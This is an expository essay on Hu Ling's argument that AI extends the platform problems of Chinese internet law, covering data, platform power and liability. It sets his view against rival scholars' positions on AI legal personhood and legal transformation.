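# Hu Ling on artificial intelligence and the core problems of internet law

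## Hu Ling's approach to internet law before the AI essays

Hu Ling (胡凌, born 1982) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on legal theory and internet law. He treats the internet as a means of production, a term from Marxist political economy for the things people use to produce goods and services, such as land, tools and machines. He had written about the internet and its regulation for most of a decade before he published two essays on artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018, when many Chinese lawyers had begun to ask whether intelligent machines would need a law of their own. One answer, the continuity claim, is that AI extends the legal problems of internet platforms and does not create a wholly new set. A platform here is a company that runs an online service through which users, sellers or workers deal with one another, and that sets the terms and collects the data.

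Hu earned a bachelor's in law in 2004 and a master's in jurisprudence in 2006, both from Peking University, and then a doctorate at the University of Hong Kong, where he studied until 2011. According to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *Hu Ling* (2021), he taught jurisprudence and cyber law at its law school from April 2012. His early papers dealt with disputes on the Chinese internet over real-name registration, privacy, and the "pushing hands" whom businesses hire to manufacture online popularity. He became vice dean in Shanghai and later moved to Peking University Law School, where he is an associate professor.

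### The internet as a means of production

The profile Peking University's *Ling Hu* compresses his method into a single sentence, which is easier to follow in steps.

Hu starts from what people make with the internet and treats it as a means of production, so lawyers have to ask who owns it, who works with it and who keeps the proceeds. Lawyers usually treat the internet as a medium of speech, or as a place where people commit familiar wrongs such as defamation and piracy.

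In *从开放资源到基础服务* ("From open resources to basic services"), Hu (2019) describes platforms as able to cheaply manage production and trade outside the boundary of the firm. A traditional manufacturer hires its workers and owns its machines, whereas a platform coordinates people it does not employ and goods it does not own. Labour, goods and data (the factors of production) therefore move more freely than before. A spare room, an idle hour or a digital copy of a film can enter the market at almost no cost.

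Moving these inputs raised legal problems because older businesses already held most of the inputs under property rights and contracts. By drawing them away, the platforms infringed those rights and created new groups with opposed interests. Marx's followers describe the economy as a base and law and politics as a superstructure resting on it, so a change in the base eventually forces a change in the superstructure. Hu (2018), in *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* ("On the architecture of cyberspace and its legal implications"), applies this model to cyberspace, arguing that it is changing the political and economic structure of society and that law, as superstructure, is changing too. Hu (2024), in *相变* ("Phase transformation"), divides the law's work into breaking and establishing. Old rules have to give way so that inputs can move, and then new rules have to settle who is entitled to what.

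Hu's method includes a distrust of novelty. In the 2018 article he complains that an endless supply of new concepts leads scholars to forget the original problems of cyberspace and follow whatever ideology is in fashion. In an article a year later, he argues that "big data era", "sharing economy era" and "artificial intelligence era" are media phrases that describe one side of the digital economy and miss the platform, which is the force that drives it. Both articles show a settled habit of thought, but they came out after his first essay on AI and so cannot prove what he believed in 2016.

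Hu applies the theory that law follows production in a way that market data could disprove, although a sceptic might object that the theory can explain any statute after the fact as the adjustment production required. His treatment of liability, or how far a platform must answer for what its users do, is an example. He predicts that if legislators set a duty that only large platforms can afford, founders of small companies will give up independence and move onto those platforms, or leave the field. If the duty is low, more founders will enter and regulators will have more to watch. He adds that the large platforms that lobby for lighter duties may well profit from heavier ones, because heavier duties push potential rivals to join them.

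### What he had written before 2017

The earliest relevant work is *The Political Economy of Governing ISPs in China*, an English-language article he published under the name Henry L. Hu (Hu, 2011). In it, he argues that internet service providers in China, the companies that connect users to the network, have always been dependent intermediaries of the government rather than neutral ones. He draws on ideas from American internet scholarship, including the end-to-end argument, an engineering principle that a network should simply carry data and leave complex processing to the machines at its edges. He also uses the layers principle, which separates the network into levels such as cables, software and content and holds that lawmakers should respect the separation, and the idea of a "generative" internet, on which anybody can build things its designers never foresaw.

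A lawsuit in the article's notes shows how dependence affected a customer. In 2007 Du Dongjin sued Shanghai Telecom, which had blocked his personal website by mistake. He wanted the company to unblock the site and reveal its blacklist and blocking mechanism. The court decided this dispute about state filtering under the company's private contract, which did not guarantee successful access to any particular website. It ruled for the company, and the mechanism stayed secret.

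Hu's larger worry in 2011 was "network convergence", a policy of letting broadcasting and telecommunications companies enter each other's business. It would turn the networks affiliated with the state broadcasting regulator into a new kind of internet provider, which he thought could choke the internet's free spirit. Whoever controlled the cables could then also control the programmes, an arrangement economists call vertical integration.

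This article only partly fits Hu's later method. He already asks who controls the infrastructure and how that affects everyone who depends on it. But in his account the change starts in the superstructure, because the government reshapes the network to serve its own regulatory goals without being forced to by any change in production. Sharma makes a similar criticism of Hu's mature work in a review of his 2024 book *数字架构与法律* ("Digital architecture and law"), arguing that a state with its own stake in legitimacy and security may not put the free movement of inputs first.

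Hu's "From Software Governance to Governance through Software" appeared in the journal *Politics and Law Review* in 2014. The title distinguishes making rules about programs, such as who may copy them, from using programs to determine what people can do. American lawyers had worked on the second idea for some years. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, treats software as a distinct form of regulation that differs from statutes. It works by rules rather than standards, and it need not be transparent to the people it governs. A judge can ask whether a driver was going at a reasonable speed, for example, while a program needs a numerical limit. These points are Grimmelmann's, not Hu's, but they explain why a lawyer interested in control would study code.

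The book, *Exploring the Political and Economic Origins of Internet Law*, followed in 2016, and its title comes close to describing Hu's method. In the same year he published an essay on the "illicit rise" (非法兴起) of the Chinese internet, an idea that reappears in the 2024 book. In Sharma's summary of that later version, China's technology companies reached their size by accumulating data through questionable means, then successfully lobbied the legal system to ratify what they had built. Hu compares the first phase to Marx's "primitive accumulation", the seizures of land and wealth that gave early capitalists their start.

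Hu wrote in 2019 that Chinese regulators normally let companies try out a new line of business, wait a year or two until the market has settled around a few dominant firms, and only then introduce technical standards, entry requirements and rules of conduct. The successful firms' interests also change. Platforms that grew by undermining the owners of films and music now hold large licensed catalogues themselves, so they have reason to want copyright enforced.

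### An illustration: one driver and one app

Ride-hailing is one of the businesses Hu discusses, and the following example is invented to illustrate it. A woman in Shanghai owns a car and has three free hours most evenings. Licensed taxi companies used to provide paid rides, and her car stood idle. She registers with a ride-hailing platform, proves her identity, switches on the app and starts taking trips. Her idle car and spare labour have become productive, and the platform didn't have to buy a car or sign an employment contract.

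Each trip leaves a record of the route, time, fare and passenger's rating. Hu describes such data as a by-product of online activity that becomes more valuable when a platform pools the records of many users. This raises the questions of who may use the pooled data, and whether a driver who moves to a competitor can take her ratings with her or must start again without them. In 2019, Hu favored letting users carry their data from one platform to another, partly because a platform that can lose its users has a reason to serve them better.

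Software automatically assigns drivers to passengers and sets fares, and neither drivers nor passengers see how. Hu warned that a platform with precise enough data has an incentive to practise perfect price discrimination, charging each customer the most they would pay. He also observed that Chinese regulators at the time rarely looked inside the algorithm and mostly policed the platform's outward conduct.

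The platform also controls the driver much as an employer could. It writes the rules, hears the complaints and can suspend her account, yet it does not bear an employer's liability for her. Hu's rule of thumb is that a platform's responsibility should grow with the depth of its involvement in the transaction, though he concedes that the line is hard to draw in practice. He classes ride-hailing among the platforms that drivers and data can leave easily, but where the company keeps strong control because it runs most of the essential services itself. A driver can use two apps at once but still cannot bargain with either company.

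Other Chinese lawyers raised similar questions without Hu's Marxist vocabulary. Zhao (2018), in *平台、信息和个体* ("Platforms, information and individuals"), argues that the sharing economy's core means of control is its use of information. Zhao accepts that using information in this way may partly replace law and regulation, because ratings and records help strangers trust each other, but warns that companies can also use the new form of organisation to get around the law.

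These questions arise however sophisticated the dispatching software is. They apply both to a program that simply sends the nearest car and to a learning system that sets the fare from millions of past trips, though with the learning system nobody may be able to explain the fare to the driver.

### Why lawyers turned to AI in 2016 and 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that many had expected computers to take longer to master. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. Guo (2018), in *"电子人"法律主体论* ("On the 'electronic person' as a legal subject"), credits the victories with spreading talk of AI throughout Chinese society.

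The legal profession joined in quickly. Chinese legal theorists made law in the information age the theme of their 2017 annual conference. Mao (2018), in *人工智能法律问题探析* ("An analysis of the legal problems of artificial intelligence"), counts more than two hundred scholars who took part in the discussions and notes that a number of universities opened research centres. Companies selling new legal services expected machines to take over part of the lawyer's job, while officials and judges hoped machines would ease heavy caseloads and make judgments more uniform. Mao also noticed that scholars trained mainly in law, cut off from the technical side, wrote mostly about values and what the law ought to be.

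Much of that writing concerned legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Lawyers call anything with this status a subject and anything without it an object. Human beings are subjects, and so are companies, which can own buildings, sign contracts and pay damages despite having no body or mind. A car is an object, so when it injures someone, the victim must sue a subject, such as the driver or the manufacturer. If an AI system is an object, existing law needs amendment at most, but if it is a subject, lawmakers have to decide what it can own, how it pays for harm and whether anyone can punish it.

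The case for treating machines as subjects relied heavily on the idea of strong AI. The philosopher John Searle used the term for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would be equivalent to a human mind, whereas weak AI is only a tool. In the Chinese legal debate, strong AI came to mean a machine with general intelligence or a will of its own. Guo concedes that the AI of 2018 had not reached the human level overall, but argues that even weak AI acts too autonomously to count as a mere object, and proposes making it an "electronic person".

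Official encouragement came on 20 July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. As Guo quotes it, the plan called for clarifying "the legal subject of artificial intelligence and related rights, duties and liabilities". The Chinese phrase can equally mean that AI should be a legal subject or that the law should make clear which person or company is responsible for an AI system. Guo moves directly from the phrase to the idea of an electronic person, which the wording allows but does not require.

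Liu (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI law research"), reports that work on AI in criminal law grew explosively from 2017 and suggests that the policy signal in the plan may have prompted this. The plan cannot have started the wider debate, because a commentator in *Beijing Youth Daily* (2017) was already demanding an independent and complete body of AI law, with clear criteria for whether AI could be a legal subject, in March 2017, four months before the plan appeared.

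Hu's first essay also came about three months before the State Council's plan identified the status of AI as a question for lawyers. In a 2019 footnote, Hu places the essay in the second 2017 issue of the bimonthly magazine *文化纵横* (*Beijing Cultural Review*), which would have appeared around April. That was after AlphaGo beat Lee but before it beat Ke.

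## The two essays on artificial intelligence

Hu's first essay on AI, *人工智能的法律想象* ("The legal imagination of artificial intelligence"), came out in spring 2017. Two years later, in "From open resources to basic services", Hu cited it for the view that AI is "productive", meaning that companies embed it deep in the production process, where it serves the platform economy. The second essay, *人工智能视阈下的网络法核心问题* ("Core problems of internet law from the perspective of AI"), came out in 2018, probably in the second issue of *中国法律评论* (*China Law Review*). The account of his argument below is based on the 2019 article and later work, not on the text of either essay, so it describes his views soon after he wrote them but not how he argued in each.

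### AI as part of production

In Hu's account, as more people trade on a platform, the company accumulates more transactions and records than it can manage by hand. It needs software to run the trades and choose which posts and advertisements each user sees, and new kinds of software to search the records for further sources of profit. Hu uses "intelligent algorithms" and "artificial intelligence" almost interchangeably for these programs, and doesn't use either term to mean a machine with purposes of its own.

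In a footnote, Hu places this development in a longer history. The German sociologist Max Weber described modern life as a process of "rationalisation", in which calculation and fixed procedure displace custom and personal judgement. Hu argues that platforms continue this process by synchronising the flows of information, physical goods, finance and labour, and that AI finally ties these flows together with less human effort, an important role but one that platforms had already defined.

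The "legal imagination" of the first title most naturally means the picture of AI that lawyers have before they draft any rule, which affects the questions they ask. Lawyers who picture a robot with a will ask whether it can own property or go to prison, while those who picture dispatch software ask who set the fare and who profits from it. Hu objected that the phrase "artificial intelligence era" hides the platform, which shows that he distrusted the robot picture. He classed the phrase as ideology and wrote that the effect of such phrases far exceeded that of the "Silicon Valley ideology" of twenty years before, the faith that networked computers would set individuals free. His 2019 argument concerns companies throughout, and the legal personhood of machines plays no part in it.

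Liu was blunter in the same year and accused scholars of AI law of manufacturing false problems. She also recalled the enthusiasm of the 1970s and 1980s, which turned to frustration when no really useful legal programs appeared. Hu's objection applies even if AI succeeds, because software that works very well gives the company running it more power over the people who trade through it, which makes his questions more pressing.

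### What AI changes in the older problems

Hu's theory of the platform has four elements: resources such as cars, rooms and labour; data; algorithms; and "basic services", the support that makes trade between strangers possible. He lists nine of these services, including payment, delivery, identity checks, credit ratings and dispute resolution. AI affects some of these elements and services more than others.

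Artificial intelligence matters most for data. The record of a single taxi ride concerns one passenger and raises a question of privacy. Once a company pools millions of these records, they become a commodity that no longer concerns anyone in particular. Better learning software makes the pool more valuable and increases its holder's advantage. Hu doubted that privacy law could correct this in China, because the country had no agreed standard of privacy and many users would happily trade theirs for some benefit. He preferred to treat data as a means of production and make it available to the users who generate it, which he called a second empowerment. The first was the cheap information and equal access to trade that came with the internet.

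A rule that lets users take their data elsewhere must specify which data it covers. Hu distinguished content that users post in public, traces that software logs automatically, the deeper knowledge a company infers from both, and basic identity details. He did not say where to begin, only that China need not be as radical as the European Union, whose data protection law had introduced a right to data portability. Inferred knowledge is the hardest case, and AI produces more of it. A prediction that a passenger will pay extra on rainy evenings comes partly from her conduct and partly from the company's software, so she and the company both have some claim to it.

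Hu's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the pool. If the pool's value lies in the aggregate, one user who leaves with her records removes almost none of it, and a model already trained on those records keeps what it learned. Portability would still help her if a rival needed her history to serve her well, but it would weaken the incumbent only if users left in large numbers.

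In 2019, Hu thought platforms competed mainly over resources, data and basic services. He considered competition over algorithms "not very evident" and thought it did little beyond cutting costs and improving matches. His main example was Wei Zexi, a student who died in 2016 after treatment at a hospital he had found through paid results on Baidu, China's largest search engine. In Hu's reading, the corrections that followed and Baidu's own efforts to become more competitive concerned the quality of what the search engine offered, not improvements to its algorithm. One advertising scandal is weak evidence for a general claim about how platforms compete. Hu also allowed that start-ups with few resources could later use better algorithms to attract users' data, provided the law let users move it.

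A dispute between the Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent, which Hu mentions in a footnote, illustrates his approach. Huawei's Honor Magic phone had a smart service, similar to an AI assistant, that turned keywords in messages from other apps into links recommending restaurants or films to suit the user's taste. The companies clashed when the service did this inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Hu saw a conflict over the user's data and attention between the company that controlled the device and the company that controlled the app, rather than a question about what kind of agent the assistant was.

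His solution came from an older dispute that didn't involve AI. Apple had ruled that tips to writers on WeChat were in-app purchases, so readers had to pay through Apple's system and Apple took a share. Hu advised regulators to keep their existing licensing rules, let users move their data, and limit themselves to checking that the user agreement was fair. He expected market pressure to make Apple drop the compulsory payment tool, and he wrote that the same analysis applied to Huawei and Tencent. It fits their dispute less well, because a tip belongs to the reader who gives it, while a message also involves the friend who wrote it and never agreed to let a phone maker's software read it.

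The remaining problem is liability, on which Hu describes two extreme positions. Defenders of neutrality treat a platform like a telephone company, which carries calls but is not liable for what callers say. Their opponents treat the platform and everything on it as one enterprise and want the company to inspect it all. Hu thinks most platforms stopped being neutral long ago, because they organise what passes through them and profit from it. Software that selects, ranks and prices makes a company even less neutral.

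Hu defines a platform's liability as the cost of managing risks it cannot foresee. A company can bear that cost early, by writing good rules and settling disputes, or later, through damages and lost reputation. It will let harm happen if the profit from doing so far exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In Hu's view, Chinese courts had got this calculation wrong in disputes between internet companies. Around 2012, most awards for unfair competition online were 400,000 yuan because later courts copied the first judgments, while the gains from taking a rival's data could be enormous. Automation could worsen the imbalance, since a program can repeat a small wrong millions of times and few victims will find it worth suing over their share.

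### The continuity claim, step by step

These positions yield an argument for the continuity claim, although Hu does not set it out in this form:

1. Platforms make money by bringing together labour, goods and data that they mostly do not own, and by controlling how people use them.
2. The central problems of internet law come from that arrangement: who may use the data, how much power the company has over users and workers, and who answers for harm.
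3. Platform companies build AI from the data they collect and use it to run the same arrangement more automatically.
4. AI therefore extends the central problems of internet law and does not create a wholly new set.

The first and third steps follow Hu closely. The second summarizes his discussion of several disputes. The fourth depends on a further assumption, that a machine raises no important legal problem beyond those of the business that uses it.

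Industrial history gives a reason to doubt that assumption. When mill owners installed steam engines, the old disputes over wages and ownership continued with higher stakes, and a Marxist could have predicted most of them. But boilers also exploded, and lawmakers needed rules on inspection and pressure that they could not have derived from any theory of the mill. Knowing who owns a machine helps a lawyer work out who should pay when it fails, but is much less help in understanding how it fails.

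Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, is a comparable test. Copyright rules for platforms were developed for services that store or link to other people's material. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright liability of generative AI platforms"), Xiong Qi (2025) grants that generative services differ from these in where the content comes from and how users obtain it, but argues that courts should treat their operators as network service providers and apply the platform rules by analogy. Under those rules, once a copyright owner notifies the company, it must take the necessary measures, which for a stored film normally means deleting a file. A generative model may hold no such file, so Xiong proposes that where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing material, the necessary measures can include changing the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output),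 a remedy that nobody required of video sites.

Some new problems will not fit an old rule so easily. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The fundamental issues of artificial intelligence law"), identifies deep-learning algorithms and the relation between humans and machines as new objects for the law to regulate, though Mei thinks the time is not yet fully right for a single AI statute. When a person comes to depend on a machine as a companion, for example, the company's power over its customer is only part of the problem.

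The third step also has a gap, because companies other than platforms build and use AI. Hu defines a platform as a company that has all four elements, and he expressly excludes firms that only provide data services. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, runs it on its own computers, and the program misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will turn to medical negligence and the manufacturer's liability for defective products. These problems are old, but they don't concern platforms, so a theory of how companies organise trade between strangers will not help much with them.

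A company that sells other businesses access to its model is much closer to the platforms Hu described. He observed in 2019 that "open" platforms no longer gave away their source code. Instead, they rented out services or user data that they had previously kept to themselves, and made developers obey their rules. He also warned that a platform has reason to copy the successful products that outside developers build on it. Developers who depend on another company's model also risk being bound by its rules and having their products copied. Hu's account of platforms thus anticipates a good part of the AI business, but his low ranking of algorithms does not, because the model is the main thing these companies sell.

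The continuity claim still holds in a modest form. It is only that AI does not create a *wholly* new set of problems, so a few new ones cannot refute it. This is a reason to identify the company that controls a system before debating what the system is, but it does not show that lawyers who understand platforms also understand AI.

A lawyer can also accept that AI continues the internet and still want to rewrite the law for both. Ding Xiaodong (2025), in *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* ("From the internet and personal information to artificial intelligence"), groups the harms from all three and argues that together they strain tort law, which was made for small-scale, deliberate injuries. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), Ma Changshan (2018) likewise describes the desktop, mobile and intelligent internet as stages of one development, yet concludes that law faces a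 revolution.

### What Hu accepts as new

Hu accepts that some things change. He writes that mature platforms have enough information to reorganise whole chains of production. A platform driven by intelligent algorithms standardises production and sales more than a traditional firm could, and the company gains a private power that traditional firms did not have. He wants the law to recognise platform companies as a new kind of market actor with distinct interests.

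His scepticism is therefore uneven. He notes that the street market and the supermarket were platforms of a sort, but he still treats the internet platform as a real break because it changed how people organise production. In 2019 he did not treat AI as a break, because it worked inside an existing organisation. By his own theory, he would have to change his mind if AI began to alter the organisation of production itself.

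### Since 2018

Hu's later work on property bears on AI even when AI is not his subject. In "Phase transformation", he discusses claims to digital goods such as game equipment, accounts, data and virtual currency. He argues that mature property rights arise when outside conditions are ripe, so that people with an interest at stake press their claims and the law confirms them, not because scholars make a good case for them. He even writes that property rules contrary to the order of production cannot appear in the digital age.

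By this reasoning, most of the philosophical debate about the electronic person would be irrelevant. Lawmakers would let an AI system own property when businesses needed it to, much as they gave companies legal personhood because the status was useful to investors and traders. A theory of machine consciousness would not make them do so sooner. The word "cannot" is the weak point in the argument, because legislators sometimes create rights that the dominant companies resist. If such a right lasted, Hu would have to explain why production had needed it after all.

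He also published an English-language book in 2024, *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons: Law, Technology, and Governance*. A commons is a resource that many people may use and no single owner can close off, such as a shared pasture or a free encyclopedia. The book continues his interest in open resources and in what happens when platforms close them off.

RegHorizon, a policy organisation, now lists AI law first among Hu's research areas in its profile, *Hu Ling*, and gives his current question as how AI "as productive organization" affects the legal system. In 2019 Hu saw AI as productive because it served an organisation, the platform. The newer phrase describes AI as itself a form of organisation. The profile is only one line long and may be worded loosely, so it cannot establish that Hu has changed his position. But if programs come to divide up work, hire other programs and settle accounts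 among themselves, with no driver or seller for a platform to coordinate, the organisation of production would change, and Hu has always said that new law begins there.

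## Rival views among Chinese legal scholars

Hu starts from the business that runs an AI system. Most Chinese scholars who wrote about AI in 2018 and 2019 started from the machine's abilities, existing legal concepts, or law's function in society. They rarely argued with him in print, so the contrasts drawn here are reconstructions.

### The electronic person

Guo defines an electronic person as a machine or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. The definition includes software without a body but excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading programs, which only follow steps that people have set.

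The argument from existing practice rests on four cases. In 2010 Paro, a furry robot seal that keeps old people company in Japan, was entered in a family register with its inventor as the father. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that federal law could treat the self-driving system in its cars as the "driver". A year later the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots electronic persons, able to compensate for the damage they cause. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot.

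These precedents are weak, and Guo concedes that they are few and that some are only proposals. The American regulator was answering a question about how vehicle safety standards apply to driverless cars, and its letter did not allow the software to own property or owe debts. The Parliament listed the new status as one option to study. Liu dismisses Sophia's citizenship as a publicity stunt by a country where women could not yet legally drive alone.

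Guo argues from history that the list of legal subjects has never been fixed. The law has not always recognized the same human beings as legal subjects, and it has at times included animals and lifeless things. This is a good answer to the claim that an electronic person is a contradiction in terms. But it shows only that lawmakers can create one, just as they could make a river or a bridge a legal person.

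Guo's more ambitious theoretical argument is that existing legal subjects rest on three elements (an underlying entity, capacities, and moral agency) and that AI has all three. Since nobody can inspect a machine's consciousness, Guo would have an ordinary adult judge it by its behaviour. By this test, a driverless car that waits at red lights and steers around pedestrians displays perception, judgement and decision, much as a human driver does. But the test undermines Guo's own definition. A program following fixed steps and a program deciding for itself can look identical from outside, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish an electronic person from a cash machine.

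Guo also makes a practical argument for electronic personhood. Suppose a nursing robot notices that supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements, which the patient thinks are a waste of money. If the robot is an object, the patient must bear the whole cost and will trust the machine less. If it is an electronic person, it acts as the patient's agent, and the ordinary rules on agents who exceed their instructions can settle the dispute. Personhood would also make the people behind a machine only indirectly liable for harm it causes and limit their liability, which Guo sees as an incentive to develop AI.

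Hu would instead ask who chose the shop and whether the manufacturer takes a commission on the nursing robot's order. His account of liability also suggests that the cap is dangerous, because a smaller penalty makes it more profitable to tolerate harm. Guo's position would be stronger than Hu's if machines made decisions that no company could steer or foresee, and if they owned enough to pay for the results. If a machine has no money, making it an electronic person mainly benefits its manufacturer.

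### The reply: humans always answer

Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A jurisprudential reflection on the legal status of AI agents"), replies that a legal subject needs both will and legal capacity. Will is the actual ability to recognise a right and choose whether to use it, or to recognise a duty and adjust one's conduct to it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and duties, and lawmakers grant it for reasons of policy. Slaves had will but lacked legal capacity because slave-owning societies refused to grant it to them.

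Feng Jie argues that companies act through the minds of their officers, in answer to the apparent objection that companies have no minds. When a director signs a contract under the company's articles, the law attributes the signature to the company, and human members stand behind every corporate right or debt. Lawmakers grant companies separate standing because it helps those people, for example by keeping the firm's assets apart from its investors' private debts. Although people make robots, a robot has no human members whose decisions the law could attribute to it.

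Feng Jie compares robots with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee beaten for stealing a banana learns that theft has bad consequences, but not that it is wrong. Likewise, a machine that derives rules from examples registers that one act brings a reward and another a penalty, but has no notion of what it ought to do. Sentencing software can find earlier cases with matching facts, but it does not understand why like cases should be treated alike.

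That part of the reply is out of date, because a language model can now explain why like cases deserve like treatment, which the sentencing software of 2019 could not do. Feng Jie could insist that the model still does not grasp the "ought" behind its explanation, but then nothing it did would count as evidence that it does, and a court would have little use for the distinction.

The argument about money is stronger. Robots start with no property, so people have to pay any compensation, whether directly as owners, makers and users, through a fund they set up, or through compulsory insurance. If they pay through a fund, the fund is the legal person and the robot is still a thing. In a footnote, Feng Jie gives the example of a dog owner who sets aside a sum as the dog's "independent property" and tells someone the dog has bitten that compensation is limited to that sum. The owner would obviously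 be avoiding part of the liability.

"Humans always answer" leaves open which human a court should hold responsible, and Hu's work is largely about that choice. Hu and Feng Jie mostly agree on the outcome but disagree about what could change it. Under Hu's theory of property, the needs of production could be enough to make a machine an owner. Feng Jie holds that an owner must have a will, so commercial need could never be enough. If businesses pressed for machine ownership for years and lawmakers kept refusing because machines lack will, Feng Jie would be right and Hu's theory would be in doubt. Feng Jie does allow that the humans behind a robot might no longer be responsible if the robot itself could profit from what it does.

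Several writers looked for a position in between. *论机器人的法律人格* ("On the legal personality of robots", 2018) keeps AI as an object in principle but would let the law use a legal fiction to treat it as a subject in particular situations. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the civil legal status of AI"), sees no obstacle in legal theory to granting AI civil legal status and suggests a compulsory insurance sum that would work like a company's registered capital. But Shi sees no urgency, because existing law can still cope, and thinks the decision should depend on human interests. This is close to Hu's view, though Shi reaches it by weighing benefits rather than from a theory of production.

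Generative AI has since revived the stronger proposal. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the establishment of AI's status as a legal subject") would give AI the status of a person with limited capacity, such as an older child, and put a guardian in charge of it. The guardian would presumably be the company that already runs the system, so Hu's question about the company's power would remain, now as a question about the guardian's power.

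### Two arguments that AI transforms law

Ma argues for much more than a new legal status. People now live in physical and electronic space at once, work alongside machines, and depend on algorithms for decisions. Ma thinks this changes what lawyers must mean by justice, who holds rights and power, and what counts as a legal act.

The last of these is the hardest for Hu. Lawyers usually ask what a person did, what the person intended and what followed. Suppose a self-driving car meets an emergency and hands control back to the passenger a moment before the crash. The passenger was holding the wheel, but the software created the situation, and hundreds of programmers wrote it. Ma accepts that courts could extend the familiar test of what a person "knew or should have known". But the test relies on experience of what usually happens, and a self-learning machine may do something that even its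 programmers could not have expected.

Much of Ma's other evidence fits the continuity claim. Ma describes platforms that write rules, punish users and settle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year, acting as a private power between the state and the public. Ma also cites Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the public benefits system between 2004 and 2007, harming thousands of people. The failure involved ordinary software and happened well before the current AI boom.

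Ma and Hu both refer to the dispute between Huawei and Tencent over user data, but they disagree about how much the law has to change. Ma thought the dispute exposed a gap in civil law, which does not define data or establish who owns it, so courts fall back on unfair competition and trade secrets. Hu thought modest regulation would be enough.

A revolution in Ma's sense would occur only if the basic ideas of act, intention and cause failed in a way that courts could not fix by assigning the risk to whoever runs the system. Strict liability, under which a business pays for harm whether or not it was careless, is a long-standing fix of this kind. Ma also describes the new order as inheriting and developing modern law, not discarding it, which is less radical than the word "revolution" suggests.

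Yu Chengfeng (2018), in *法律的"死亡"* ("The 'death' of law"), makes a stranger and better argument. It draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that law's main function is to keep certain expectations stable even when people disappoint them. A weather forecaster who expects sun and gets rain should change the forecast, but a landlord whose tenant doesn't pay should go on expecting the rent, and the courts exist to back that expectation. Yu calls this refusal to adjust "deep non-learning", a play on AI's "deep learning".

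The law's refusal to learn saves a great deal of effort. Without ownership, for instance, someone with a bicycle would have to reach an agreement with everyone who might want it. Legal title makes that negotiation unnecessary. Legislatures do learn and amend statutes, but they do so slowly and between cases. In Yu's account, this delay between meeting a problem and changing the rule lets people rely on the rule in the meantime.

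Machine learning shortens the interval. A system can watch each person, predict what that person will do and adjust its treatment immediately, so each situation gets its own narrow rule instead of one general rule for everybody. Enforcement also changes. People once obeyed the law because they were afraid to break it, but a car that cannot exceed the speed limit makes speeding impossible. A smart contract, a program that carries out a deal automatically once its conditions are met, removes the need to threaten anyone with court. Yu argues that law as people have known it may die if the interval disappears altogether.

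Yu recognises that this would make equal treatment harder to defend, because a machine can cheaply treat everybody differently. It would also threaten some freedom that depended on enforcement being expensive, since the state left alone what it could not afford to police. Yu takes this second point from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig.

The weak step in Yu's argument is the move from code enforcing a rule to code replacing the expectation behind it. A smart lock might shut out a tenant who has paid, because the bank was slow to report the transfer. The program has worked as written, but if the tenant says "I have a right to be inside" and somebody with authority will hear the complaint, law still performs the function Luhmann described. Yu's prediction comes true only if tenants like her stop insisting on their rights and start adapting their behavior to the lock, or if nobody with authority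 is left to hear them.

In that case Hu's theory would have missed something important. He asks who controls the system and who profits, which assumes that people can still make claims against the controller. The danger Yu describes would remain under a different owner, because a public agency could run the same software with the same effect. But the two scholars have similar views on causes. Yu says that the shift from land and labour to data provides the economic basis for a change in how law, as superstructure, operates, and this is consistent with Hu's account.

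### Liu's attack on false problems

Liu reaches sceptical conclusions similar to Hu's, but with different arguments. She first complains that scholars call almost anything AI. Many started from the 2015 death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, which the press called a killing by a robot. She argues that the machine was ordinary automated equipment and that the death was an industrial accident. Others classed thefts from cash machines as AI crime, although China has had cash machines since 1987.

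By her strict standard, a truly intelligent entity should communicate, know itself and the outside world, pursue goals and create. A ride-hailing company's dispatch software is not AI by that standard. Hu includes such software because of what it does for the company, whether or not it has any inner life.

Liu relies mainly on legal doctrine, the method of reasoning from a field's settled concepts to consistent answers. On criminal liability for machines, she argues that deleting a program's data is not punishment, because punishment condemns an offender and inflicts a loss the offender can feel, in order to prevent further crime. Repair shops routinely delete data without punishing anyone. On copyright, she argues that a machine's poem is not a work, because a work must express human thought and feeling. She concludes that AI leaves the foundations of law untouched and challenges only the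 application of existing knowledge to new settings.

None of Liu's argument depends on who owns the machine or earns money from it. She comes near Hu's subject once, when she warns that developers of court software may hide their commercial interests in it, but she treats this as a reason for courts to be cautious, not the basis for a theory. The difference matters because Hu expects settled concepts to give way when production requires it, while Liu trusts that they will remain in place.

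She is right against him only if courts resolve disputes over data and platform power with existing legal categories and no new entitlements. Her argument is strong on robot defendants but much harder to defend on pooled data, because that dispute is about what the categories should be.

### Feng Xiang: political economy with machines that want things

Hu's lack of interest in the will of machines does not follow from his Marxism, as the work of Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, shows. Feng's lecture of April 2019, printed as *人工智能让我们害怕什么?* ("What does AI make us fear?") (Feng Xiang 2019), covers much of the same ground as Hu. Feng argues that companies offer services free or cheaply in return for personal information. They trade that information constantly, so it is already property in practice, though not by statute. They also govern through what Feng calls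 hard rules. A railing down the middle of a road keeps cars in their lanes without any need to persuade drivers, and the "agree" button on a phone constrains its owner in much the same way.

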